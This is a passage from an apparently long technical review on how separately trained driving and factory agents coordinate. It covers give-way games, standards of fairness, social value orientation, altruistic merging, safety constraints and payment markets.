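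SPACeR's cars are meant to be a more realistic alternative. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues scored 38 driving systems in SPACeR traffic, in traffic from an imitation model, and in recorded traffic. The scores from recorded traffic agreed less with those from SPACeR traffic than with those from the imitation model's traffic. The researchers take this as a sign that SPACeR's cars react more, but unrealistic traffic could also lower the agreement.

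Neither team tested its cars with a live human driver. Cornelisse and colleagues call the link between their results and real roads an open question. Driving simulators could offer a safe way to run the first tests with people.

### Whose conventions to learn

A car that copies human driving learns the habits of the particular people it copies. Cornelisse and colleagues trained their anchor on expert drivers in the United States, whose habits may not suit another country or even the average American driver.

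In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate drivers in Singapore, who keep left, and tested it on simulated roads in Boston, where traffic keeps right. In one scene, a car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. None of the four cars in the scene reached its destination.

Their solution lets the policy practise by self-play on a map of the new city, with a KL penalty for diverging from what it learned in the old one. A policy that moved from Boston to Singapore without practice succeeded 42 per cent of the time. After practice, the best versions succeeded 87 to 94 per cent of the time, although their training included no driving data from Singapore.

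Most of this gain came from staying on the road. Off-road failures fell from 36.0 to 0.9 per cent of scenes, and collision failures fell from 3.9 to 0.7 per cent. The map specifies the direction of traffic, so the cars did not have to learn which side to use. Every moving car in the test ran the same policy, so the success rate does not measure how well the cars would drive among local drivers.

A policy that also had 3,200 recorded scenes from Singapore, totaling eight hours of driving, did only modestly better. Local habits may therefore matter less than road layout, but the realism measure does not directly assess signals, horns or courtesy gestures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map can't capture local driving culture. Copying that culture more closely would also copy its faults, and people may disagree about whether a custom is fair, as the next section discusses.

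Some human conventions also come up rarely in everyday traffic. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall does not show that a particular training method was at fault.

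An officer's raised palm is partly a convention, since another gesture could have meant "stop", and it overrides the traffic light. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, points out harder cases, in which the car loses sight of the officer or someone who isn't an officer waves it through a red light. Thirty minutes of ordinary driving could easily include no junction where someone is directing traffic, so a car can learn from a small sample which side of the road people use without learning what their hand signals mean.

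## Disputes over who gives way

A car that does not know a local convention, such as which side of the road to use, can learn it from a few observations because it gains nothing by using the other side. In a dispute over who gives way, however, two cars can each predict the other's goals exactly and still conflict, because whichever goes second loses time. Their designers may agree that the outcome should be fair but disagree about which outcome is fair.

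### Going, waiting and a coin toss

In the give-way game, a car gets 3 for going first, 1 for waiting while the other goes, 0 if both wait and −10 if both go. Besides the two equilibria in which one car always goes and the other always waits, there is a third, in which both choose at random. If the other car goes with probability q, the two actions earn:

going: 3(1 − q) − 10q = 3 − 13q

waiting: 1·q + 0·(1 − q) = q

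A car will randomise only if going and waiting earn the same on average, which happens at q = 3/14, or about 21 per cent. When both cars go with this probability, both wait 62 per cent of the time, exactly one goes 34 per cent of the time, and both go 4.6 per cent of the time. Contesting priority in this way earns each car an average of 3/14, or about 0.21, which is less than the 1 it would get by always waiting for a car that always went.

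Going less often would help only slightly. If both cars use the same probability of going, the best choice is 1/7, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.29, but either car could then gain by going more often on its own.

Real cars that both wait can try again. If they can do so as often as they like without penalty, the equilibrium probability of going falls to 2/13 per attempt, and one encounter in twelve ends in a crash. Each car's average payoff is 1, which is still no better than always giving way.

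Now suppose both cars can see the same coin toss, and heads means the northbound car goes first. Each car averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, since the car that should wait would get −10 instead of 1, and the car that should go would get 0 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that a fair coin suits symmetric games like this one, in which the players could swap places without changing the payoffs. The coin gives the highest total and equal shares, so every impartial standard of fairness recommends it.

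The cars could use a clock instead of an actual coin, with northbound cars going first in even-numbered minutes, for example. A traffic light does something similar by alternating. But both companies have to adopt the same signal and read it the same way, which is itself a convention.

### Deadlocks in narrow streets

The three robotaxis that blocked one another in Austin in October 2026 had no shared signal of this kind. The person who filmed them said, according to 凤凰网, that parked cars lined both sides of the street. The Waymo kept edging forward and the Cybercab reversed to make room, but after several moves back and forth they were still stuck.

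At least one car therefore tried to give way. On a street that narrow, one car may have to back up before another can pass, which takes more coordination than waiting. The deadlock may have come from a lack of space or badly timed moves rather than from each car trying to go first.

The evidence is limited to a video, a blog post and a user-uploaded news item. It shows that separately built systems can deadlock, but not how the companies trained them. Herger suggests that cars prepared for erratic human drivers now meet robotaxis that are erratic in a different way, but offers no evidence about their training.

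Cars from the same company can get stuck too. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* describes a video of three Waymos that blocked a dead-end street in December 2025, two of them so close that their front fenders seemed to touch. Not every blockage involving cars from different companies is a dispute over priority. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports one that began when a Waymo turned into the wrong lane.

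One way researchers have tried to settle such encounters is to decide in advance which car leads. *Bi-level Actor-Critic for Multi-agent Coordination* (2019) describes a simulated merge in which a car received a reward of 50 for passing first, 10 for passing second and −10 for a collision. The car on the main lane was the leader and the merging car was the follower. Before training, a crash was about as likely as either car going first. During training, the main-lane car went first more and more often. Two companies could use this method only if they assigned the roles the same way.

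Another approach is to let the cars communicate. In *MADRaS* (2020), a driving simulator, two learning cars that trained together shared their actions at every step and had to pass one at a time through a gap between two parked cars. Both succeeded in about 83 per cent of tests.

A car can also try to infer what the other driver will do. In March 2021, Killing, Villaflor and Dolan studied a narrow passage with oncoming cars of unknown cooperativeness. *Reinforcement Learning based Negotiation-aware Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) covers a similar encounter. The learned system finished sooner than a planner that looked a fixed distance ahead, apparently because it hesitated less, and it could pause at a suitable spot to let the other car pass. The researchers also tested it on a real car. This approach works best when the other driver has already decided what to do. If two cars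 using it meet, each may wait for the other to signal its intention.

Cole (2026), in *Post-Training of Vision-Language Agents for Decentralized Autonomous Vehicle Coordination*, a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, tackles this case. Four simulated cars reach a junction at the same time, with no traffic signals and no radio link. Cole starts from Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that reasons about camera images before it plans a path, and adds a reward for being predictable:

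r_social = −(1/n) · Σ_j ‖ o′_j − f(o_j, a) ‖

Here n is the number of neighbouring cars, o_j is what the car and neighbour j can both observe, and a is the car's action. A learned model f predicts what they will observe next, and o′_j is what they actually observe. The car loses reward when its movements differ from the prediction. This penalty is meant to make a car that intends to go set off early and steadily, so that the others can confidently let it pass.

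However, predictability doesn't determine who should go. A stationary car is very easy to predict, so the added reward could favour the deadlock it is meant to prevent. Four cars that all set off early and steadily are also predictable, but they collide. Cole treats the collision rate as a hard constraint to avoid encouraging cars to force their way through.

According to the thesis's abstract, training was unfinished and the benchmark results were pending. Early checks found that the reward was stable and that the added penalty averaged about 0.02 per step, but they do not show whether the penalty reduces deadlocks. Cole also plans to test the cars with unfamiliar partners, which is the most important test for traffic that mixes cars from several companies.

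### Agents with different standards of fairness

A coin toss seems fair when both cars have the same amount at stake. If twenty cars are queuing behind one of them, one could argue for letting that side go first, but also for taking turns.

Stastny and colleagues study this problem in a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different concerts.

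| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The researchers compare outcomes using welfare functions, rules for scoring how good an outcome is for the group. A rule that adds the payoffs favours Bach, by 5 to 4. A rule that counts only the worse-off player's payoff favours Stravinsky, by 2 to 1. A rule that multiplies the payoffs favours a coin toss between the two concerts, whose average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 multiply to 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. All three rules are impartial because they ignore which player is which.

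Some demands have no impartial defence. If two players had to choose between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player would do better with the latter, but it has a lower total, a lower minimum and more inequality, so insisting on it would be selfish. In less extreme cases, a player can appeal to whichever impartial principle favours it.

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) gives examples of arguments that language-model agents make when they bargain over shares of the road. One is that automated cars deserve a larger share because they can safely drive closer together. Another is that human-driven vehicles need more space. Both claims can be true, so the facts alone do not determine the right split.

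The argument that this causes trouble for learning agents has four premises:

1. Companies train their agents separately and do not agree beforehand on how the agents should treat each other.
2. Some encounters have several outcomes that are stable and efficient, and the companies rank them differently.
3. Reasonable standards of fairness can favour different outcomes.
4. A training method that produces cooperation settles on one of these outcomes, either because a designer chose a standard or by chance.

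Two agents that each cooperate well with the partner they trained with can therefore still fail with each other if they have settled on different outcomes.

Stastny and colleagues tested this with two training methods. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent accounts for how its update will change the other agent's next update. In approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), an agent trains one policy to maximise a chosen welfare function and another to punish, and switches to the punishment policy when its partner defects.

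Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, which each have only one obvious way to cooperate. They did worse in two asymmetric bargaining games, especially when they had different welfare functions. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives exact figures for one of these, the repeated concert game. The table shows each player's average payoff per round over 40 training runs or pairings.

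| Method | Trained together | Trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |
| amTFT, both maximise the total | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| amTFT, both averse to inequality | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| amTFT, one of each | not applicable | 0.00, 0.00 |

Training LOLA agents separately halved their combined payoff, although no designer had chosen a standard of fairness. Some runs had settled on Bach, some on Stravinsky and some on alternating between them. With amTFT, agents that shared a welfare function lost almost nothing, while agents with different welfare functions kept going to different concerts and earned nothing. Neither agent could respond, because amTFT doesn't count a different choice of concert as defection.

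The second bargaining game produced the opposite mistake. Players collected some coins jointly and others alone. Collecting only the joint coins gave the highest total but benefited one player more, so a policy that favoured equality occasionally let the other player take a solo coin. An amTFT agent that maximised the total treated some of these moves as defection and punished them.

These results show that the failure can happen in two-player games built to contain the problem, but not how often traffic or factories have the same structure. Both methods rely on knowing the partner's reward function, which competing companies would probably keep secret.

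### Flexibility and its cost

Companies could avoid the problem by agreeing on one welfare function before they train their agents. Stastny and colleagues expect full coordination to become impractical as systems grow more complex, so they also propose a simple protocol. Each agent announces a list of welfare functions it is willing to follow, and the two agents pick one at random from those on both lists. If the lists don't overlap, each agent falls back on its own default policy.

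The next table shows the payoffs in the concert game when player 1 prefers the highest total and player 2 prefers equality.

| | Player 2 insists on equality | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 insists on the highest total | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 accepts either | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Two flexible players do reasonably well, but each would do better by insisting if the other stayed flexible. These are the payoffs of chicken, so the players now disagree about who should be flexible instead of which concert to attend. This does not happen when players only have to choose a side of the road, because both sides are equally good and a player who accepts either one gives up nothing.

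In the November paper, Stastny and colleagues made agents flexible without any announcements. Each agent has a list of welfare functions it accepts. When it sees that its partner is following a different function from that list, it picks again at random from the list. It punishes the partner only for behaviour that no function on the list would justify. In the concert game, pairs of agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had nothing in common. But an agent that accepts either function ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on.

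The March draft illustrates the advantage of stubbornness with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A buyer's agent whose directors forbid paying more than $16,000 for a house can win the negotiation, provided the seller knows about the limit and has not made a similar commitment. A car that never backs up has the same advantage. Flexible cars will let it through, which gives its company a reason not to change it, but two such cars will block each other.

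### Fairness during training

Researchers can also build fairness into the learning process. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, by Kim and Sycara, introduced a method called FCGrad in August 2025. Each agent has two objectives: its own expected reward and the group's average. For each objective, the agent computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to its policy would raise that objective fastest.

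If the gradients g_own and g_group do not conflict, the agent follows a weighted sum of the two. They conflict if their inner product is negative, meaning that a step along one would lower the other objective. The agent then follows the gradient of whichever objective is lower, after removing the part that would harm the other:

own reward below average: g = g_own − (g_own · g_group / ‖g_group‖²) · g_group

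own reward above average: g = g_group − (g_own · g_group / ‖g_own‖²) · g_own

Suppose g_own = (2, 0) and g_group = (−1, 1), whose inner product is −2. A disadvantaged agent moves along (1, 1), which raises its own reward and leaves the group's average essentially unchanged. An advantaged agent moves along (0, 1), which raises the group's average without affecting its own reward.

Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough step by one agent lowers neither objective, provided the other agents keep their policies fixed. This guarantee cannot protect every agent at once. The method redistributes reward, so if a disadvantaged agent gains while the average stays the same, another agent must lose.

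They tested it in three games. In Unfair Coins, each coin's colour shows which of two agents it belongs to, and 15 out of 16 coins are green. An agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin belongs to the other agent, that agent loses 2. In Cleanup, four agents collect apples that grow only if an agent clears waste. In Harvest, four agents share apples that stop growing back if they pick too many. The table gives the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all agents earn the same.

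| What the agents follow | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Own reward only | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Weighted sum, ignoring conflicts | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

FCGrad had the lowest inequality of these four, but in the first two games a plain weighted sum achieved most of the improvement. In Cleanup, FCGrad agents earned about the same average reward as agents trained only on the group average. The results come from four training runs per method.

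In Unfair Coins, equalising the agents' earnings can reduce their total. When each agent takes only its own colour, the green agent earns 15 and the red agent earns 1 from 16 coins. For them to earn equal amounts while still collecting every coin, the red agent has to take an average of 3.5 green ones, which leaves each agent with 4.5 and lowers the total from 16 to 9. Many people would not call that outcome fairer, since the green agent loses three times what the red agent gains from each green coin the red agent takes.

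The method might not solve the give-way game either. If the other car goes with probability q, going more often changes a car's own reward at a rate of 3 − 14q and the average at 2 − 14q. The two objectives conflict only when these rates have opposite signs, which happens when q is between 1/7 and 3/14. When one car always goes and the other always waits, either car would lower both its own reward and the average by changing, even though one gets 3 and the other gets 1. The proof that rewards become equal assumes that conflicts keep arising, which Kim and Sycara acknowledge may not hold in practice. A policy that could follow a shared signal, or remember whose turn it was, might reach a fairer result.

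### Urgent and ordinary jobs at one machine

The same disagreement arises in a factory when customers' jobs differ in urgency. Suppose two jobs reach a machine together, each needing it for an hour. The urgent job's customer loses 5 by waiting, and the ordinary job's customer loses 1. If the ordinary job goes first in a share f of such encounters, the average loss is 5f for the urgent job's customer and 1 − f for the ordinary job's.

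| Rule | Ordinary job goes first | Cost to urgent customer | Cost to ordinary customer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost | Never | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal costs | One time in six | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| Equal turns | Half the time | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

All three rules are defensible. Tossing a coin, which settled the give-way game for identical cars, gives equal turns here but at three times the lowest possible cost.

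Customers would find it easier to agree if each had the urgent job half the time. Each customer's average cost per encounter would then be 0.5 under the lowest-cost rule and 1.5 under equal turns. As in Smartfactory, this would not help a customer who never has the urgent job.

Agents that share a random signal can still clash if they apply different rules to it. If the urgent job's agent follows the equal-costs rule and the ordinary job's agent expects equal turns, both claim the machine in a third of encounters. If they swap rules, both hold back in a third of encounters and the machine stands idle. Schmid and colleagues trained the agents in their simulated factories together, so their results don't show how often separately trained agents would clash in this way.

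When jobs belong to separate customers, only each customer knows how much a delay would cost them. Under the lowest-cost rule, each customer gains by calling every job urgent, unless they have to pay to make that claim, as they would with the payments covered in a later section.

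## Rewards that count other agents' interests

In the disputes over who gives way, each agent wanted the best outcome for itself. A designer can change what an agent wants by adding other agents' rewards to its own, as the route-choice experiments did with delay. Many driving researchers do this with social value orientation, a measure from social psychology that expresses a person's concern for others as an angle φ:

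utility = cos φ · (own reward) + sin φ · (other's reward)

At 0° an agent is egoistic and counts only its own reward. At 45° it is prosocial and counts both agents' rewards equally, and at 90° it is altruistic and counts only the other agent's reward. At a negative angle it is competitive and gains when the other agent loses.

Suppose a car on a motorway can hold its speed or slow down to let another car merge. Slowing down delays it by 2 seconds and saves the merging car 5 seconds. If each second is worth one unit of reward and holding speed scores zero, then slowing down scores 5 sin φ − 2 cos φ.

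| Angle | Weight on own reward | Weight on other's reward | Score for making room | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | −2 | Hold speed |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.1 | Make room |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 5 | Make room |

The car starts to make room when tan φ exceeds 2/5, at about 22°. At 45° it makes room whenever its own loss is smaller than the other car's gain. At 90° it gives its own delay no weight, so it would wait a minute to save the other car one second.

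Full altruism also fails when two altruists meet. In the give-way game, each car at 90° would rather wait while the other goes. If they choose at random, as in the equilibrium from the previous section, both wait 86 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for selfish cars. Two cars at 45° do not disagree about who goes first, because either order gives the same total, but they still need a convention to pick one.

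An angle can't represent every kind of concern. *Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game* lists a separate equality-seeking orientation, in which a player tries to make the two payoffs as equal as possible, and no weighted sum does that. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, two players at 45° would choose Bach, so a designer who picks 45° favors the highest total over equal shares.

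### Estimating and learning the angle

In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) used the angle to predict how human drivers behave. They learned a reward function from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101. For each candidate angle, they computed the path a driver would take if everyone involved chose their best response. They treated the angle whose path came closest to the driver's real path as the most likely.

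Over 92 merges, this method cut the squared error in predicted position by 25 per cent, compared with a model in which drivers treat each other as moving obstacles. With every driver fixed at 0°, the same method cut the error by only 5 per cent. Merging drivers tended to be more competitive than other drivers.

However, the estimates can change within seconds. In one merge, a driver in the main lane looked selfish, then prosocial while dropping back to open a gap, then selfish again once the other car had merged. An angle that changes this fast may describe a manoeuvre better than a personality, and it can also reflect motives that the reward function leaves out. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023) considers two cars that would pass a merge point 0.2 metres apart. Human drivers would widen that gap for safety, but a model whose reward depends only on keeping a preferred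 speed would not. If the reward function omits the wish for a safe gap, a cautious driver who drops back will look generous.

The estimate is also reliable only while the cars are affecting each other. When Schwarting and colleagues simulated a driver with a true angle of 80°, the estimate was vague before the merge, accurate during it and wrong afterwards. A car therefore may not have a reliable estimate of an unfamiliar driver's disposition before they interact.

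*Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces CoPO, a method that learns the angle during training. CoPO alternates between two updates. Each car first improves its policy on a mixture of its own reward and the average reward of nearby cars, weighted by an angle drawn from a bell curve. CoPO then shifts the curve's mean and spread in the direction that would have made the policy update better for all the cars on average.

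The table shows the percentage of cars that reached their destinations in five simulated settings.

| What the cars maximise | Roundabout | Junction | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 70.8 | 60.5 | 82.9 | 72.4 | 61.1 |
| Mixture, angles fixed around 0° | 62.4 | 70.2 | 60.5 | 71.3 | 59.1 |
| Average of nearby cars | 65.7 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 71.6 | 6.3 |
| Average of all cars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
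| Mixture, learned angles (CoPO) | 73.7 | 79.0 | 86.1 | 79.7 | 65.0 |

CoPO helped most at the junction without signals, where cars trained on their own reward rushed into the middle and blocked it. With angles fixed around zero, the gain was about half as large, so some of the benefit may come from variety among the cars rather than concern for others. At the roundabout, the gain was smaller than the variation between runs.

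Giving every car the average reward of all cars failed completely. Peng and colleagues explain that it is hard to attribute a change in that average to any one car's actions. With 40 cars on the road, each car's own reward makes up only a fortieth of the average.

The CoPO results are now mainly of historical interest. Each training run contained a little over 2,000 hours of driving, a tiny fraction of Gigaflow's. Gigaflow's cars learned to handle busy junctions while maximising only their own rewards, so counting other cars' interests may have made up for a shortage of practice in CoPO.

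### Altruistic cars at a motorway merge

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, studied a harder version of the merge. Four autonomous cars share a simulated motorway with 20 human-driven ones, and one vehicle has to join from a ramp. The autonomous cars tell each other by radio what they see, but not what they plan to do. In simplified form, each one's reward is:

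R = cos φ · own + sin φ · (sin θ · autonomous cars + cos θ · human drivers)

The second angle, θ, divides the car's concern between other autonomous cars and human drivers. The researchers set it to 45° to treat both groups alike. A car's own reward rises with speed and distance travelled and falls with abrupt changes in acceleration. The researchers measure a human driver's interest by that driver's speed, and give less weight to drivers further away. The altruistic part of the reward also includes a bonus of 0.5 if the vehicle on the ramp merges successfully.

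The cars learned by deep Q-learning over 15,000 episodes. To keep the environment stable during learning, one car trained for four steps while the others kept their policies fixed. The others then adopted its new policy.

In 2,000 test episodes, a human-driven vehicle usually failed to merge when each autonomous car's reward counted only its own interests or only those of the autonomous cars. When the rewards also counted human drivers' interests, the vehicle failed to merge in 12.2 per cent of episodes. In one example, an autonomous car slowed down and changed lanes to open a gap while the others sped up out of the way. When the merging vehicle was itself autonomous and more risk-tolerant, cars with selfish rewards still kept it out in over a third of episodes.

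The researchers trained cars at many values of φ and found the fewest crashes and failed merges somewhere between the two extremes. With only one altruistic car among selfish autonomous ones, the merge failed in 74.4 per cent of episodes, and vehicles travelled an average of 268.5 metres, compared with 334.4 metres when all four autonomous cars were altruistic.

The test's design accounts for some of this contrast. Toghi and colleagues chose starting positions so that no car could open the gap alone. Vehicles in the simulator also can't stop, so one that fails to merge hits a barrier at the end of the ramp. A real driver could often slow down and wait for the next gap, so altruism would help less on a real road.

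The merge bonus also had a large effect, ten times that of the other parts of the reward according to the 2021 paper, though Toghi and colleagues describe it only as significant in the 2022 journal version. The altruistic cars were largely learning to earn a bonus for helping a vehicle that the designers had chosen. On a real motorway, a car would have to work out for itself which of many vehicles needed help.

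In a follow-up, *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) studied human drivers whose disposition the cars do not know. They distinguished aggressive drivers from egoistic ones, since someone can drive aggressively without being selfish. They trained altruistic cars among simulated drivers with a wide range of behaviour, at motorway exits and merges, and added a filter that removes high-risk actions before the car chooses. They concluded that coordination among the autonomous cars matters more when the surrounding traffic is more aggressive.

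In the 2021 experiment, rules rather than people controlled the "human" cars. Rahmani and colleagues say these two standard sets of rules, one for keeping a distance and one for changing lanes, are poor at reproducing how individual drivers vary and adapt. In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 400 publications on cooperative driving and found a similar gap in the wider field, where most evaluation still takes place in simulation, on curated benchmarks or offline.

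### Whether real cars should be altruistic

The argument for allowing cars that count other people's interests onto the road depends on four claims, each open to challenge: the cars can measure those interests, other people gain more from the cars' help than the passenger loses, selfish drivers won't take advantage of the cars, and companies and buyers will accept the passenger's loss.

**Measuring interests.** A car can detect another driver's speed but not whether they are late for a flight. A reward based on speed or delay treats everyone's time as equally valuable, which is sometimes wrong, but a rough measure is often good enough. In the merge example, a prosocial car still makes the right choice if it overestimates the other driver's saving by a factor of two, because the true saving of 2.5 seconds exceeds its own loss of 2 seconds. Observed delay is also harder to fake than a customer's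 claim that a job is urgent, although a driver who pushes forward may look more hurried than they are.

A car that slows down to make room also delays the traffic behind it. If that car and three cars behind it lose 2 seconds each, they lose 8 seconds in total to save 5, so a car that counts everyone's time should hold its speed. Toghi and colleagues checked for this problem and found that both autonomous and human-driven cars travelled further on average when the autonomous ones were altruistic. That average can still hide a loss to the car that opened the gap, and it comes from a simulator in which failed merges end in crashes.

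A courteous car's passenger may sometimes benefit too. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* (2023) compared five strategies for courteous driving and found that courteous cars could benefit themselves, particularly in heavy traffic. The best strategy depended on the goal. In moderate and heavy traffic, the strategy called Egoism gave better mobility and fairness than the one called Altruism, but worse safety.

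If a car always yields, other drivers have a reason to push in. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, an agent with an angle above about 34° cooperates whatever its partner does, so a selfish partner can exploit it by defecting. Toghi and colleagues' simulated humans followed fixed rules, so they could not learn to do this.

People sometimes cooperate less with AI agents than with other people. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) compared about 600 people in Japan with about 600 in the United States. Each played a prisoner's dilemma or a similar game of trust once, for money, against a person or an AI agent. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people, and felt bad about exploiting people but not machines. The Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. *The art of compensation* (2024)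 cites a review of more than 90 experiments in which people generally behaved more selfishly towards artificial players.

One reply is to make the car fair instead of always generous. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), people played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and knew whether that partner was a person or a machine. They cooperated with fair agents about as often as with people, but less often with selfish agents or agents that always cooperated. But the players exchanged messages before each choice, which drivers at a merge can rarely do. A car also has to recognise unfair treatment before it can respond. A later section covers how agents can sustain cooperation without any altruism.

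**Acceptance by companies and buyers.** Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed a representative sample of people in Germany about how automated cars should behave in everyday traffic. Participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. But they didn't have to act on their answers, and someone who accepts a small risk in principle may still prefer a car that gets them to work sooner.

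A buyer also has little reason to be the first to choose an altruistic car. Toghi and colleagues' single altruistic car achieved almost nothing, and in the Ingolstadt route experiment, selfish cars gained while the cars that counted others' delays lost time. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that users could set their own car's angle, but then each buyer could lower it and rely on others to keep theirs high.

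A company with a large fleet has a better reason to make room for merging cars, because more of them are its own. Suppose it owns a share s of the cars on a road, so that a merging car belongs to it with probability s. If slowing down delays one of its cars by 2 seconds and saves the merging car 5 seconds, its fleet saves 5 × s seconds on average, which exceeds the delay once the company owns more than 40 per cent of the cars. Below that share, a regulator could require every company's cars to meet the same minimum standard for yielding, so that no buyer gains time by choosing a car that yields less.

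### Limits on behaviour

Counting others' interests in a car's reward and limiting the car's behaviour solve different problems. A car whose reward ignores others can still be safe. If it holds its speed and leaves another car waiting on the ramp, it is inconsiderate but may not break any safety rule. But a car whose reward counts everyone's interests might accept a small risk of a crash to save many people time.

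*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) explains why a penalty in the reward can't guarantee safety. Suppose ordinary manoeuvres score between −1 and 1, a crash scores −r, and crashes happen with probability p. Crashes lower the average score by only p·r. With r = 1,000 and p = 1 in 100,000, the reduction is 0.01, so training might favour a policy that crashes this often if it also completes slightly more overtakes.

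A larger crash penalty, r, makes learning harder. To hold the probability of a crash, p, to one in a billion, r must be far above a billion. At r = 10 billion, the average loss from crashes is 10, but the variance of the score is roughly p·r², or 100 billion. This variance obscures the smaller differences in score that come from ordinary driving, and the car would need about a billion attempts to experience even one crash.

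Their solution splits the policy in two. A learned part chooses what the researchers call desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to each nearby car, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. A second part, which does not learn, then searches for the path that best fits those desires. It rejects any path that leaves the road or comes too close to where another car is likely to be at that moment.

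They demonstrated this on a double merge, where cars enter from both sides and some have to cross to the other. The learned part's reward also counted the comfort of all the other vehicles, but this term could not override the limit on the car's actions. The demonstration used proprietary software and had no comparison system, so it does not show how much either part contributed. Valiente and colleagues similarly combine concern for others with a filter on risky actions.

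Competing companies can adopt a limit without agreeing on how much one passenger's time is worth compared with another's. An inspector can also check whether a car keeps its distance more easily than whether its reward gives enough weight to others' interests. But the limit is only as reliable as the car's predictions of where others will go, and a driver who knows that the car must brake can still exploit it by cutting in front.

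### Shared rewards in a factory

A factory's sole owner can build concern for other agents into the rewards without asking anyone's permission, and a small amount can be enough. A Smartfactory agent that lets a high-priority job go first may lose 1 while the other agent gains 5, so it yields at any angle above 11.3°. In Refinery, the refiner gives up 0.02 so that the consumer can earn 5, which requires an angle of only 0.23°.

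Giving every agent the factory's total reward would bring back the credit assignment problem. The closest evidence of how serious this could be comes from traffic, where Peng and colleagues' cars learned nothing useful from the average reward of all cars. As a possible compromise, each agent could receive credit for its own job plus a weighted share of the rewards of agents waiting for the same machine, whose results it can affect. In Peng and colleagues' car park, success fell to 6.3 per cent when cars maximised only the average reward of those nearby, which suggests that an agent's own reward should not be left out.

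If several firms owned the agents, each could share rewards among its own agents, but the conflict would then be between firms. Toghi and colleagues' cars had a similar problem when their rewards counted only each other's interests and they left the human driver on the ramp. Sharing rewards across firms would require each customer to let its agent accept losses for a competitor's benefit. Customers would also have the same reason to exaggerate their jobs' urgency as under the lowest-cost rule in the previous section. A customer whose jobs are always low-priority would have no reason to agree to share rewards without getting something in return.

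## Payments, penalties and contracts between agents

A factory customer whose jobs always have low priority gains nothing by letting others go first for free, but might do so for a payment. Suppose a Smartfactory agent with a job worth 1 reaches a machine just before an agent with a job worth 5, and only one of them can finish in time. If the second agent offers 2 for the machine, the first earns more by accepting than by doing its own job, and the second still gains 3.

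The payment makes the first agent share the loss it causes the other agent. Even a self-interested learner responds, because the payment appears in its own reward. Any payment between 1 and 5 leaves both agents better off, and its size determines how they divide the gain.

The range of acceptable prices depends on what would happen without a trade. Schmid, Belzner and colleagues (2018), in *Action Markets in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two agents with an equal chance of reaching a coin that is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. If they race for it, they average 0.5 and 1. If the second agent pays the first 1 to step back, each ends up with 1, so the second agent gains nothing compared with racing, but at a price of 0.75 both gain.

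### One step of a stochastic market game

Schmid and colleagues add such payments to a stochastic game and call the result a stochastic market game:

(G, A₁ᵐ, …, A_Nᵐ, M)

G is the original game and Aᵢᵐ is agent i's set of market actions, such as making an offer. The market function M takes the state, all the market actions and all the rewards, and returns an adjusted reward for each agent. One training step goes as follows:

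1. Each agent's policy picks an ordinary action and a market action.
2. The environment moves to the next state and computes the ordinary rewards.
3. The market function lists all offers to sell in one table and all offers to buy in another. A trade takes place wherever the two match.
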